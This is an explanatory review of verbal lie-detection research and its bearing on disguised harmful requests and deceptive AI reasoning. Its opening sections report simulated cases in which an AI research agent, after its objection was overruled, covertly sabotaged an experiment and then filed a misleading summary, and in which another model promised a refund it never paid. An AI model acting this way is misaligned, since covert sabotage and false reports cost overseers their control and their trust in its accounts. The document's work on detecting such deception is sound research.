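# Do the Verbal Cues of Human Lying Help Detect Concealed Harmful Intent in AI Use and AI Reasoning?

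## The question and the terms it needs

Verbal lie detection means judging whether a statement is a lie from its words alone, without using the speaker's face, voice or pulse. Psychologists have studied it for decades, and computer scientists joined them once software could count and compare words in bulk. The differences they find between liars and truth tellers are mostly small. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled 25 years of research on automated methods and found an average accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods that trained people score by hand are about as accurate.

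Two newer problems look at first like the problem of detecting human lies. People sometimes ask AI systems for help with something harmful and word the request as ordinary work. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning occasionally contains a plan to mislead the person the model is working for. Someone trying to detect either might reasonably turn to psychologists' research on lying. Whether that research helps depends on what the person or model is hiding, which varies more than the word "deception" suggests.

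### Four cases

A man breaks into a house on Tuesday evening and later tells the police he was at the cinema. To hide a past event, he has to describe an evening that never happened. Researchers have studied this kind of lie far more than any other. As late as 2013, Sooniste, Granhag and colleagues complained in *True and false intentions* that virtually all deception research dealt with past actions.

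Their own experiment tested lies about future plans. Seventy students in Gothenburg had ten minutes to prepare an errand in Nordstan, the city's main shopping mall. Half of them planned to buy two gifts. The other half planned to leave a memory stick with "illegal" material on a particular shelf in a shop, and prepared a cover story about shopping in case anyone stopped them. Before anyone set out, the experimenters told the students to imagine a security check at the mall entrance, and an interviewer asked them about their errand. Both groups said they were going shopping. The liars were concealing something that had not happened yet, so no camera footage or witness could contradict them.

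The third case comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which describes simulations in which AI models did office and research work with a good deal of freedom. In one, a fictional founder, Marcus, is closing down his startup with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is running on his laptop. The company's files show a $35,000 transfer to Marcus personally. When an investor asks why the final payout looks low, Marcus tells the model to write a short, friendly reply that doesn't "get into the weeds". Later he asks it to clean up a spreadsheet and points to the line recording the transfer, calling it an outdated leftover from scenario planning. GPT-5.5 does both tasks. It refuses only when Marcus asks it to rewrite the board minutes to imply that the board approved the payment. Until then, his instructions sound like ordinary office requests, and he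 hides that their purpose is to keep the investors from learning about the money.

In another of the simulations, the model itself hid what it was doing. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was working as a research agent in a fictional AI project and had objected to an experiment that the team decided to run anyway. In its written reasoning, it noted that cancelling the job would alert the team and concluded that the key was "to intervene subtly". It made a change that left the experiment without effect, considered in its reasoning whether to mention anything, and posted a summary describing a routine, successful run. The change was obvious from the reasoning, but the team reading the summary did not know about it.

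### Lies, errors and concealed intent

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional definition of lying as stating to another person something you believe to be false, with the intention that they believe it. Lying therefore requires a mismatch between what somebody says and what they believe, whether or not the statement is true. A politician who says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is mistaken rather than lying if the enemy has none. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, while believing that he is elsewhere. Ibbieta is lying, even though his comrade happens to be in the cemetery.

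So checking whether a statement is true differs from checking whether its writer is lying. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, built collections of texts around this distinction, labelling an argument deceptive when it contradicted what its writer reported believing. Someone who believes the sun circles the earth but writes the opposite to look well informed is being deceptive under this definition, even though the statement is true.

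People can also deceive without lying. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him last night. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a palter, a true statement made to mislead, and on the traditional definition it isn't a lie. Keeping quiet isn't a lie either, because lying requires a statement. Some writers reject this requirement and count deliberate withholding as lying. The narrow definition is more useful for detection, though, because lies and other forms of deception may well leave different traces. A method that looks for signs of false statements, for example, can't detect Mary's deception if everything she says is true.

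Sooniste and colleagues use "intention" to mean a state of mind that precedes one's own action, often involves some planning, and usually brings a strong commitment to carrying the action out. Concealed harmful intent is a plan to cause harm that the speaker or writer does not disclose. It may come with a lie, as in the mall experiment, or without one. Someone who asks a locksmith how a certain lock works makes no claim that could be false, whatever they plan to do with the answer. Many people also lie about their plans without intending harm, such as an airline passenger who tells a security officer about an invented conference to cover up an affair.

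A disguised request is one made to an AI system for a harmful purpose in wording that looks legitimate. Marcus made two. His instruction to keep the reply short and friendly makes no claim, but his request about the spreadsheet relies on a false story about scenario planning. Under the traditional definition, even that story isn't a lie, because one can't lie to something one takes for a non-person, such as a robot. This hardly matters for detection, since the story still contradicts what Marcus believes. He was given away by other documents in the folder, which included the record of the transfer and a note from the lawyer telling him not to notify investors until she had approved the figure. In a safety overview of its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI likewise singles out serious cases in which the risk comes from the broader context and no explicit request reveals it.

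Deceptive reasoning is written reasoning in which a model works towards giving someone a belief that the model itself takes to be false. That raises the awkward matter of what a model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, admit that it is difficult to say in general, and accept any of three kinds of evidence:

- The conversation itself contains clear proof, such as the result of a tool the model has just used.
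- The model gives one answer under some pressure or incentive, and the opposite answer when researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible.
- The model did well in training on material that it could not have mastered without absorbing the fact.

They look only for statements that a model believes to be false, and leave out deceptive intent and misleading truths. Gemini's summary is hard to classify by that standard, because the run had finished without an operational error and the deception was mostly in what the summary omitted.

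Timing can also determine whether a statement is a lie. The website Claude World describes a simulated business in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund for an expired chocolate bar and never sent it, after reasoning that "every dollar counts". The promise was a lie about the model's intention if the model had already decided not to pay when it wrote to the customer. If it changed course later, it only broke a promise, but the wording of the email is the same in both cases.

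A model's reasoning need not contain any lie. As far as anyone can tell, Gemini's remark about intervening subtly honestly described what it went on to do. Someone reading a model's reasoning may therefore be looking for something closer to a confession than to the false account a police interviewer listens for. Lynch and colleagues still treat such passages with caution, because written reasoning may not faithfully reflect why a model acted as it did.

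### Why lying might show in words

A verbal cue is a feature of speech or writing that is more common in lies than in truths, or the reverse. No obvious law requires such features to exist. Velutharambath and colleagues review the theories that predict them, which rely mainly on four ideas.

The burglar was not at the cinema, so he has no memory of being there to draw on. Memories of real events tend to include sights, sounds, where things were and the order in which they happened, and an invented account should have less of this detail. Reality Monitoring, a method that scores statements for such detail, came from this idea.

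A liar also has more work to do than an honest person, because he must make up his story and keep it free of contradictions. This effort should make his language simpler, with shorter sentences and fewer words like "but", "except" and "without", which take some thought to use because they draw distinctions. A third idea is that a liar who fears punishment or disapproval may distance himself from his story by using "I" and "my" less, using "they" more, and hedging more. Negative emotion may also show in his wording.

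The last idea is about strategy. The burglar knows that if he names the friend who came along, the police will phone the friend, so he stays vague about anything they could look up. The verifiability approach judges a statement by how many of its details someone could check, so it depends on the liar expecting a check and avoiding such details.

Each of these traces can have an innocent cause. People speaking a second language give simpler and less detailed accounts even when telling the truth. The pronoun cue seems to reverse between cultures. Some studies that Velutharambath and colleagues cite found that liars used the first person less in individualist cultures and more in collectivist ones. Psychologists developed all four ideas for human speakers, so it remains open whether any of them applies to a typed request or a model's reasoning.

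### From effect size to accuracy

Researchers report the strength of a cue as an effect size, which is the difference between the average lie and the average truth on that cue, measured in standard deviations. They write it as d or as g, which is nearly the same but includes a correction for small samples. An effect size can be converted into a measure that is easier to picture.

Suppose truth tellers mention more sensory details than liars, and each group's scores form a bell curve of the same width. The two averages lie g standard deviations apart. Put a cutoff halfway between them and call every statement below it a lie. The cutoff is then g/2 standard deviations from either average, and the share of each group that falls on its correct side is Φ(g/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the sample holds as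 many lies as truths, the same number is the overall accuracy:

accuracy = Φ(g/2)

Loconte and colleagues use this formula to compare methods. For single cues that software extracts by counting words from a dictionary, they give g = 0.26, which corresponds to an accuracy of Φ(0.13), or 55.2%. If fifty of a hundred statements were lies, using such a cue would classify about 55 statements correctly, compared with 50 by chance. The verifiability approach has g = 0.49, and Φ(0.245) is 59.7%. At g = 1.03, the formula gives Φ(0.515), or about 70%. They report roughly this level for Reality Monitoring and for Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a checklist of 19 features expected more often in accounts of real events than in invented ones.

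A g of 1.03 is a large effect by the usual conventions of psychology, but a method with that effect still gets three answers in ten wrong. A method would need a g of about 2.56 to reach 90% accuracy. Combining weak cues helps slowly, because even if the cues were equally strong and independent, their joint effect would grow only with the square root of their number. It would take about sixteen cues of 0.26 to match one of 1.03. Real cues overlap (a statement with fewer details also tends to be shorter), so in practice the number would be higher.

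A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of mistake, missed cases and false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of deceptive or harmful cases that a method flags. The false-positive rate is the share of honest or harmless cases that it flags. With g = 1.03 and the cutoff in the middle, these are about 70% and 30%, and moving the cutoff improves one but worsens the other. The base rate is the share of all cases that are deceptive or harmful. Laboratory studies usually set it at half. At an airport it is very small, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms.

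All of these figures depend on ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether a statement was a lie or an intent was harmful. Loconte and colleagues rank ground truth by strength. It is strongest when researchers can verify the statement itself, for instance against a video or a staged crime. It is weaker when they know only that participants were told to lie, weaker again when they infer the lie from a court's decision, and weakest when they rely on someone's impression that the speaker was lying. Ground truth is hard to establish for disguised requests because it depends on what the user plans to do, which whoever reads the request seldom finds out.

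These terms make the question testable. Does a feature or method that separates human lies from truths also separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or deceptive reasoning from honest reasoning? The test requires requests whose purpose the researchers know, and written reasoning for which they have independent evidence of what the model took to be true and what it told the user.

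## Meta-analyses of verbal cues

A single experiment on lying may involve only a few dozen students, so its result depends a lot on which students took part. To get a steadier estimate, researchers do meta-analyses, in which they collect the studies of a cue and average the effect sizes. In the most widely cited one, *Cues to deception* (2003), the psychologist Bella DePaulo and her colleagues gathered 1,338 estimates of 158 cues, from foot movements to the amount of detail in a story.

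### Single cues

Most of the 158 cues had no reliable link with lying. The median effect size, ignoring direction, was 0.10. Someone using a cue with an effect of that size would classify 52% of statements correctly, by the formula Φ(g/2).

The amount of detail was one of the better verbal cues. Lies contained less detail than truths, with an effect size of −0.30 (95% confidence interval −0.38 to −0.21), which corresponds to an accuracy of about 56%. Liars also talked for less time, and their stories were somewhat less plausible and less logically structured.

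Liars' accounts had fewer ordinary imperfections, such as self-corrections and admissions of forgetting something, contrary to the popular belief that liars stumble over their stories. An honest witness may say, "It was Tuesday, no, Wednesday, because I was at the dentist on Tuesday." Liars may leave out such slips because they think it would make them look unsure.

All of these cues can be assessed only in a story, and an instruction like Marcus's to keep a reply short and friendly doesn't contain one.

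Software can look for some of the same differences by counting words from prepared lists. *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) pooled 44 studies of this kind, covering 79 cues. The results mostly fit the theories about effort, emotion and memory. Liars' language showed signs of greater mental effort and more negative emotion. Liars also distanced themselves more from the events they described, and used fewer words about thinking and about what they had seen, heard or felt. But they did not sound more uncertain than truth tellers, which counts against the idea that hedging is a sign of lying.

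These differences were small overall, and they varied with the kind of event, its emotional tone, the speaker's motivation and how much the speaker was interacting with someone else. So a word count that works on one kind of lie may fail on another. Counting is also crude, since a program may count "I see" as a reference to sight even when the speaker means "I understand". The more recent figure from Loconte and colleagues for cues of this kind, 0.26, is close to DePaulo's for detail.

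### People as lie detectors

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents in which 4,435 people tried to fool 24,483 others. The judges assessed strangers after a brief encounter, without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time on average, which corresponds to an effect size of about 0.20. A cutoff on detail alone should do slightly better, even though many of the judges could also use the speaker's face and voice. Judges were more accurate with lies they could hear than with lies they could only see.

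*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) reports that people who assess credibility for a living do no better than anyone else at spotting lies, and that individuals barely differ in this ability.

The 54% is the average of judges' accuracy on truths (61%) and on lies (47%), so they believed more than half of the lies. Psychologists use the term "truth bias" for this tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants.

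Because judges do better on truths, their overall accuracy depends on how many of the statements are true, and experimenters ordinarily fix that at half. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) takes up this problem in a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data. It starts from truth-default theory, according to which people presume that others are honest until something makes them suspicious. Bond and DePaulo's two rates are enough to show why the mix matters. If p is the share of lies, and judges go on recognising 47% of lies and 61% of truths whatever the mix, then

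accuracy = 0.47p + 0.61(1 − p)

| Share of lies | Accuracy of the average judge | Share of accusations that are correct | Accuracy of someone who believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 92% | 10% |
| 50% | 54% | 55% | 50% |
| 10% | 60% | 12% | 90% |
| 1% | 61% | 1% | 99% |

When one statement in ten is a lie, the judge looks more accurate than in the laboratory, yet about seven accusations in eight fall on an honest person. Someone who believed everything would do far better on accuracy while never catching a lie. Truth bias is therefore a sensible habit wherever most people are honest, and a costly one for an investigator whose job is to find the exceptions. (Real judges probably grow more suspicious when they expect more lies, so the two rates would shift somewhat.)

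### Weak cues or wrong cues

These poor results may arise because people look for the wrong cues. In a survey of beliefs about lying in 58 countries, the most common belief in 51 of them was that liars' eyes give them away, but DePaulo's meta-analysis doesn't support the idea that liars look away more. If mistaken beliefs are the problem, teaching people the right cues should fix it. Another possible explanation is that liars give away so little that even a perfectly informed judge would often be wrong.

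Hartwig and Bond tested the two explanations with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to study how people judge things they can't observe directly. In this model, a cue's validity is its correlation with actual lying, and its utilisation is its correlation with the judge's impression that the speaker is lying. Hartwig and Bond report a validity of −0.20 and a utilisation of −0.37 for the amount of detail. Judges are right to be more suspicious of stories with less detail, but the amount of detail correlates more strongly with their suspicion than with actual lying.

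With many cues at once, a judge's accuracy, here also a correlation, is roughly a product of three numbers:

accuracy ≈ R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub> × G

R<sub>e</sub> measures how well the best combination of the cues predicts lying, and R<sub>s</sub> measures how consistently the judge's verdicts follow the cues. G measures how closely the judge's way of combining the cues matches the best way. The full equation has another term for anything useful the judge picks up that the researchers didn't measure. G should be low if people rely on the wrong cues, and R<sub>e</sub> should be low if the cues themselves are weak. When R<sub>e</sub> is low, nobody can do well. With R<sub>e</sub> at 0.4, even a judge with perfect G and R<sub>s</sub> would reach only 0.4.

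Hartwig and Bond first examined what judges respond to, using 66 cues in 153 samples. Speakers who seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) or ambivalent (0.49) tended to strike judges as liars. Eye contact was only weakly related to their judgments (−0.15), although people around the world name the eyes first when asked how to spot a liar. People seem not to know what guides their own judgments, and seem to judge better than their stated beliefs would suggest.

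They then compared the cues that go with seeming deceptive to those that go with being deceptive. The two sets overlapped substantially, with correlations of 0.59 in one analysis and 0.72 in another. The final lens model analysis found a very strong match between them. So people rarely rely on the wrong cues, and the main limit on their accuracy is that the cues are weak. Hartwig and Bond conclude that widening the differences between liars and truth tellers would help more than teaching people which cues are valid.

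### Combining cues

Cues that are weak individually might be stronger in combination. *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) collected studies that had predicted lying statistically from two or more cues, covering 144 samples, 9,380 speakers and 26,866 messages. The predictions were right nearly 70% of the time, or nearly 68% in the more exact figure that Matsumoto and Hwang (2020) quote, compared with 54% for people judging unaided.

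Matsumoto and Hwang present the 68% as a result about clusters of nonverbal behaviour. But the meta-analysis combined cues that observers could see or hear with written language, the content of speech and overall impressions of the speaker, so the figure can't be attributed to the face and body alone or to words alone.

Some arithmetic shows how weak cues can add up. Suppose that each of k cues separates lies from truths by d standard deviations, and that someone adds up each statement's scores on all of them. The gap between the average lie and the average truth is now kd. The scores also spread out more, but chance variations in independent cues partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √k. Dividing the gap by the spread gives the joint effect:

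joint effect = kd / √k = d√k

For sixteen cues of 0.26 this gives 0.26 × 4 = 1.04, which is where the earlier figure of sixteen cues comes from.

Real cues overlap, though, and the loss can be large. If every pair of cues has a correlation of r among lies and among truths, the joint effect becomes

d√(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

With a modest correlation of r = 0.2 between cues, the combined effect of the sixteen cues is only 0.52, and accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. Adding more cues of the same kind would help little, because the combined effect cannot exceed d/√r, which here is 0.58, or about 61% accuracy.

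By that calculation, 68% is surprisingly high, since it requires a combined effect of about 0.94. Some of the cues in those studies may have been stronger than 0.26, or overlapped less than in this example. The result may also reflect overfitting. When researchers choose the weight of each cue to suit a particular group of speakers, they also fit chance patterns in that group, and the same weights do worse on new people. Hartwig and Bond left out stepwise regression because it uses the data to select the cues, which overstates how well they predict lying. But the samples averaged only about 65 speakers, which is few enough for ordinary fitting to inflate the result too, unless the researchers tested their weights on speakers they hadn't used to choose them.

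### Higher stakes

A common objection to these studies is that students who lie because an experimenter told them to have very little to lose. Real liars may fear prison, and under the leakage hypothesis their fear and guilt should show in their behaviour even when they try to hide them. If that is right, laboratory studies understate how detectable serious lies are, including lies that conceal harmful intent.

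DePaulo and colleagues found that cues to deception were more pronounced when people were motivated to succeed, especially when their motive concerned their identity rather than money or other rewards. The cues were also stronger when people lied about transgressions.

Later results are less encouraging. Hartwig and Bond looked for conditions that make lies easier to detect, including the speaker's motivation and strong emotion, and found that detection accuracy was stable across settings. Bond and DePaulo compared studies with low and high motivation, and the high-motivation studies included statements by suspects in serious crimes. Motivated speakers looked more deceptive whether or not they were lying. This makes sense, because an innocent suspect may also be nervous that nobody will believe him.

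The two sets of findings could both be right. DePaulo and colleagues measured cues one at a time, and a few cues could become clearer under pressure while the overall chance of catching a lie stayed much the same. But the overall chance matters more to someone hoping to catch liars, and on that measure the case for leakage looks weak.

### How small studies exaggerate

Even these modest effect sizes may be too large. The psychologist Timothy Luke argues this in *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), using published data and Monte Carlo simulations. In such a simulation, a computer generates many imaginary studies of a cue whose true effect the researcher has set. The researcher can then add conditions found in real research, such as small samples and a preference for publishing striking results, and see how much the published average differs from the true effect.

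If a cue has a true effect of 0.10, the median in DePaulo's meta-analysis, and a study compares 30 liars with 30 truth tellers, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 0.26. One such study might find an effect of 0.36 and the next −0.16. To be statistically significant by the usual standard, the effect found must be at least about 0.52 in either direction. Any significant result from a study this small would therefore be far from the true value.

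Only about 6% of such studies would reach significance, and about one in seven of those would show an effect in the wrong direction. If journals published only the significant results in the expected direction, the average published effect would be about 0.63, six times the true effect. A meta-analysis of those studies would look reassuring because they all found an effect in the same direction, but averaging them would not recover the unpublished results.

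The problem is worse when a cue has few estimates. Even if journals published every study, the average of five such studies would have a standard error of about 0.12, which is larger than the effect itself. DePaulo and colleagues had between eight and nine estimates per cue on average, and far fewer for some cues. With 158 cues, some will also rank high by chance. If none were related to lying, about eight would still be statistically significant at the 5% level.

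Luke concludes that the published research contains too little information to tell whether any given effect is real or a false positive. His conclusion applies to detail too, because the confidence interval around its effect of −0.30 accounts for chance but not for missing studies. Other researchers have noticed that the longer psychologists study a cue, the smaller its average effect tends to become, which fits his argument.

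Researchers are unlikely to have overlooked a powerful cue. Luke writes that "if strong cues existed, we likely would have found them by now". Small samples and selective publication mostly make effects look bigger than they are, and there is now enough data to rule out large ones.

### What researchers agree on

Experts disagree about verbal cues, which isn't surprising given data like these. *What have we learned about cues to deception?* (Luke, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 50 researchers who had published studies of deception cues in the previous 15 years. It asked about eight common cues and defined consensus in advance as 80% agreement.

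Only one cue, looking away, reached that level of agreement. BBC Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar* reports that 82% of the experts agreed that liars are no more likely than truth tellers to look away. Fewer agreed that liars give fewer details (72%) and that they don't seem more nervous (70%). For the other five cues, agreement was around 50% or lower. Two of those were verbal cues that sound like common sense, whether a story is consistent and whether it makes sense.

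The experts agreed even less about what makes cues stronger. The survey asked about the effects of the stakes and the speaker's motivation, preparation and mental effort, using 32 combinations of a cue and a condition. At least half of the experts gave the same answer for 17 of the combinations, always that the condition made no difference. As for why cues occur, 55% of the experts saw strong or robust support for the idea that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. About three-quarters saw little or no support for microexpressions, the fleeting facial movements that some security programmes have trained staff to look for.

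Some of these opinions fit the evidence poorly. In DePaulo's meta-analysis, nervousness had an effect of 0.27 and detail had an effect of −0.30, so they separate lies from truths about equally well. Yet most experts accept detail and reject nervousness. Luke and colleagues know of no body of research showing that the effect of nervousness is near zero. They suggest that more recent work on verbal cues may have persuaded people about detail, but they admit that the basis for the opinions is unclear.

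Pär Anders Granhag, who worked on the survey, is more confident about another verbal cue. He told BBC Science Focus that when someone's statement contradicts the facts an investigator already holds, the person is highly likely to be trying to deceive. The person may still have misremembered, particularly if the event was long ago. The investigator also needs to have the facts first, so the words alone are not enough. Luke makes a similar point about everyday life, where people who catch someone lying usually do so because they have a receipt, a text message or a witness.

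## Experiments with content-based methods

Content-based methods judge a statement by what it contains. To try to compensate for the weakness of single cues, an assessor can score many features of the statement systematically instead of relying on a general impression, or an interviewer can ask questions that liars find harder to answer than truth tellers do.

### Scoring two alibis

Suppose two people write statements for the police saying they were at the cinema on Tuesday evening. Anna is telling the truth, and the other, the burglar from the earlier example, is lying.

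Anna writes:

> I got to the Odeon at about ten to eight and paid by card. My friend Lena had gone to the wrong screen, and by the time I found her we had missed the start. A man behind us kept rustling a bag of crisps. Lena asked him to stop, and he said, "It's nearly empty." We left at half past ten. No, it must have been after eleven, because the last tram had gone and we had to get a taxi.

The burglar writes:

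> On Tuesday evening I went to the cinema and bought a ticket and some popcorn. It was dark and I sat near the back. The film was exciting, with a lot of loud explosions, and I thought the ending was clever. Afterwards I was tired, so I didn't go anywhere else.

An assessor using Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) looks for 19 features, usually in the transcript of an interview:

| Group | Criteria |
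|---|---|
| The account as a whole | Logical consistency; unstructured telling; quantity of details |
| Specific contents | Links to a time and place; descriptions of interactions; reproduced conversation; unexpected complications |
| Peculiar contents | Unusual details; superfluous details; details reported accurately but misunderstood; related outside associations; the speaker's state of mind; the perpetrator's state of mind |
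| Contents related to motivation | Spontaneous corrections; admitted gaps in memory; doubts about one's own testimony; self-deprecation; pardoning the perpetrator |
| The offence | Details characteristic of that kind of offence |

Anna's statement has about seven of these. It is consistent, ties events to a time and place, describes people reacting to each other, and includes a line of conversation. Lena's mistake is an unexpected complication, the crisps are a superfluous detail, and Anna corrects herself about when they left. The burglar's statement has three at most. It is consistent, mentions a time and place, and describes what he thought and felt.

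Reality Monitoring (RM) has no standard list of criteria. One common version has eight, and a shorter one counts only sights, sounds, times and places. By the shorter version, Anna's account includes nine such details, made up of three times (ten to eight, missing the start, after eleven), three places (the Odeon, the wrong screen, the row behind) and three sounds (the rustling, Lena's request, the man's answer). The burglar's account includes six (Tuesday evening, afterwards, the cinema, the back, the dark and the explosions).

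The verifiability approach uses the same details, but the assessor counts only those that somebody could check. All nine of Anna's details count, because she paid by card and names the friend who was with her. The burglar has none that count, since he doesn't name a companion, a particular cinema or an exact time.

| Method | What the assessor counts | Anna | The burglar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBCA | Criteria present, out of 19 | 7 | 3 |
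| RM (short version) | Sights, sounds, times and places | 9 | 6 |
| Verifiability approach | Those details that somebody could check | 9 | 0 |

Real pairs of accounts rarely differ this clearly. If Anna had gone alone and paid cash, her account would lack most of its checkable details even though it was true. Another assessor might also score her account differently. Her remark about the last tram is a spontaneous correction, which counts as a sign of truth in CBCA, but it is also reasoning, which counts as a sign of invention in the longer version of RM.

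### Criteria-Based Content Analysis and Reality Monitoring

CBCA began as working rules that experts used to assess testimony, especially in cases of child sexual abuse, where the court often has only one person's word against another's. Max Steller and Günter Köhnken merged several experts' lists into the 19 criteria in 1989. RM came from a theory that Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published in 1981 about how people distinguish their own memories from things they have imagined. Other researchers later used it to judge other people's statements.

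Both methods rely on real memories being richer in detail than invented accounts. CBCA also counts admitted memory lapses and self-criticism as signs of truthfulness, because truth tellers tend to assume they will be believed and so can risk including them.

*Validity of Content-Based Techniques to Distinguish True and Fabricated Statements* (Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues, 2016) pooled 56 studies of the two methods and found an average effect of g = 1.03, or about 70% accuracy. RM did slightly better than CBCA (1.26 against 0.97), but the difference was not statistically significant. Effects in individual studies ranged from slightly below zero to more than 3.6.

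Much of that variation depends on how the researchers turned criteria into a verdict:

| How the study classified statements | Number of studies | Average effect (g) | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the total score on the criteria | 27 | 0.51 | 60% |
| By an assessor's own verdict | 6 | 1.09 | 71% |
| By statistically weighted criteria | 23 | 1.70 | 80% |

The bottom row is the least trustworthy, despite its impressive result, because only three of its studies corrected for overfitting. Those three had an average effect of 1.19.

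An experiment by Wolf and Steller (1997) shows how much overfitting can inflate an effect size. Thirty women described giving birth. Half of them had never given birth and had prepared their stories for a week. A weighted combination of 18 criteria classified all thirty women correctly. But with 18 adjustable weights and only 30 statements, some set of weights would separate the two groups perfectly about nine times in ten even if the scores were random numbers. Simpler scoring of the same interviews gives an effect size of around 1, which is still large but far below the 3.7 used in the meta-analysis.

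The meta-analysis accidentally counted this study twice, as a thesis and as a book chapter. Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues (2019) published a correction that removed the duplicate and lowered the overall effect to 0.98, or 69% accuracy.

Missing studies could matter more than the duplicate. Oberlader and her colleagues had tested for them with a procedure called trim and fill. If small studies with large effects far outnumber those with small effects, the procedure assumes that some of those with small effects were never published, and adds hypothetical ones to restore the balance. One version found no missing studies. Another added 14 and cut the effect to 0.58, or 61% accuracy.

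Simulations later showed that when a set of studies is biased, the usual methods of meta-analysis can find a nonexistent effect up to 100% of the time. *Validity of content-based techniques for credibility assessment* (Oberlader, Quinten and colleagues, 2021) therefore reanalysed an enlarged set of 71 studies with several methods of correcting for bias. Depending on the method, the estimates ranged from no effect to a large one, according to *Meta-Analyses on the Validity of Verbal Tools for Credibility Assessment* (Oberlader, 2019), the thesis that contains this work. Only one correction method performed well under conditions the researchers had set in advance, and it indicated a moderate to large effect for CBCA and RM. So CBCA and RM probably do work, but nobody can say precisely how well. A third technique, Scientific Content Analysis, failed to separate truths from lies.

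In *Reality Monitoring*, a separate meta-analysis of RM, Gancedo, Fariña and colleagues (2021) pooled 40 studies and found a lower figure, an effect of d = 0.54 for the total score, or 61% accuracy. That is close to the 0.51 for total scores in the table above, and about 60% accuracy seems a fair expectation for someone who simply adds up the criteria.

Gancedo and colleagues also report what each criterion contributes:

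| RM criterion | Effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Information about time | 0.51 |
| How easily the story can be reconstructed | 0.44 |
| Realism | 0.42 |
| Clarity | 0.36 |
| Sensory information | 0.36 |
| Information about place | 0.25 |
| Emotions | 0.02 |
| Reasoning and other mental operations | −0.11 |

The total score distinguishes true accounts from invented ones hardly better than information about time alone, probably because the criteria overlap. A vivid account tends to be clear, realistic and full of sensory detail. Information about time was also the only criterion with an effect consistent enough for the researchers to expect it in new settings. Emotions don't help at all. Reasoning is slightly more common in invented accounts, as the theory predicts, but in children and adolescents it is more common in true ones.

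Even with an effect size of 1.03, a court would have to either accept many invented accounts or reject many true ones. Oberlader and colleagues calculated that an assessor who wanted to accept 95% of true accounts would also have to accept 73% of invented ones. To accept only 1% of invented accounts, an assessor would have to reject about 90% of true ones.

CBCA has no official cutoff, partly for this reason. Its developers treat the presence of the criteria as evidence that an account is true, but their absence as evidence of very little, because a simple event gives a witness little to describe and some honest people don't feel like talking. In practice, CBCA is one part of a longer procedure, Statement Validity Assessment, in which an expert also considers factors such as the witness's age and verbal ability, how the interviewer asked the questions, and how complex the event was. Most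 experiments leave these steps out, so they may understate what a good expert can do. They may also overstate it, since the extra steps rely on the expert's judgment and nobody has established norms for how rich a story a person of a given ability should be able to invent.

Real cases seem to give better results than laboratory ones (1.66 against 0.95), but only six of the 56 studies used real cases, and the difference was not significant. Ground truth is also a problem in real cases, because researchers often count an allegation as true if the accused confessed. A suspect has more reason to confess when the accusation is detailed and convincing. Detailed statements will then end up in the "true" group partly because they are detailed, which makes the method look more accurate than it is.

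### Details that somebody could check

The verifiability approach relies on the burglar avoiding details that the police could check. But he needs detail to sound believable, so he may offer some that nobody can check, like his opinion of the ending. Interviewers can make lying harder by warning people that they will look for checkable details, because truth tellers can then add more of them and liars mostly can't. Most other lie detection methods get worse when the subject knows how they work.

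*Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) pooled 28 estimates and found that truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars, with an effect of 0.49. The effect was much larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi, and smaller when participants had an incentive to seem credible. The smaller effect with an incentive is a bad sign for real use, where liars usually have a very strong one. Palena and Caso (2021), in *The Verifiability Approach*, found a similar effect of 0.42 from 20 estimates. Neither meta-analysis found good evidence that liars give more uncheckable details than truth tellers.

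In *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate one of the method's best results. They noted that a recent review had found 13 published reports on the method, and that at least one of its three inventors had worked on each. Theirs was the first fully independent study they knew of. They also published their hypotheses and coding rules before collecting data, which made it harder to adjust the analysis afterwards to find an effect.

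Seventy-two people took part in an experiment at the University of Amsterdam. Thirty-four of them stole a statistics exam from a mailbox and copied it, while the others went about their usual business on campus for 15 minutes. An experimenter then told everyone that an exam was missing and that they were suspects. Participants learned that the interviewer would look for checkable details, had ten minutes to prepare, and wrote an alibi by hand. If the interviewer believed them, they entered a draw for €35.

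Truth tellers gave 7.2 checkable details on average, and liars gave 3.8. The effect size was 0.50, less than half of the 1.14 in the original study, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero (0.02 to 0.98). The replication met the standard for success that the researchers had set in advance, which was a significant effect in the predicted direction. The effect also shrank by about as much as one should expect, because large replication projects in the social sciences have found effects about half the original size even for results that replicate.

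Counting all details, checkable or not, gave a larger effect (0.80) than counting only the checkable ones. The same was true in the original data, where the effect was 1.56 for all details and 1.14 for checkable ones. In both studies, counting only checkable details, the step that gives the method its name, made it less accurate. Verschuere and colleagues ask whether that step is worth the trouble, and these results give little reason to think it is.

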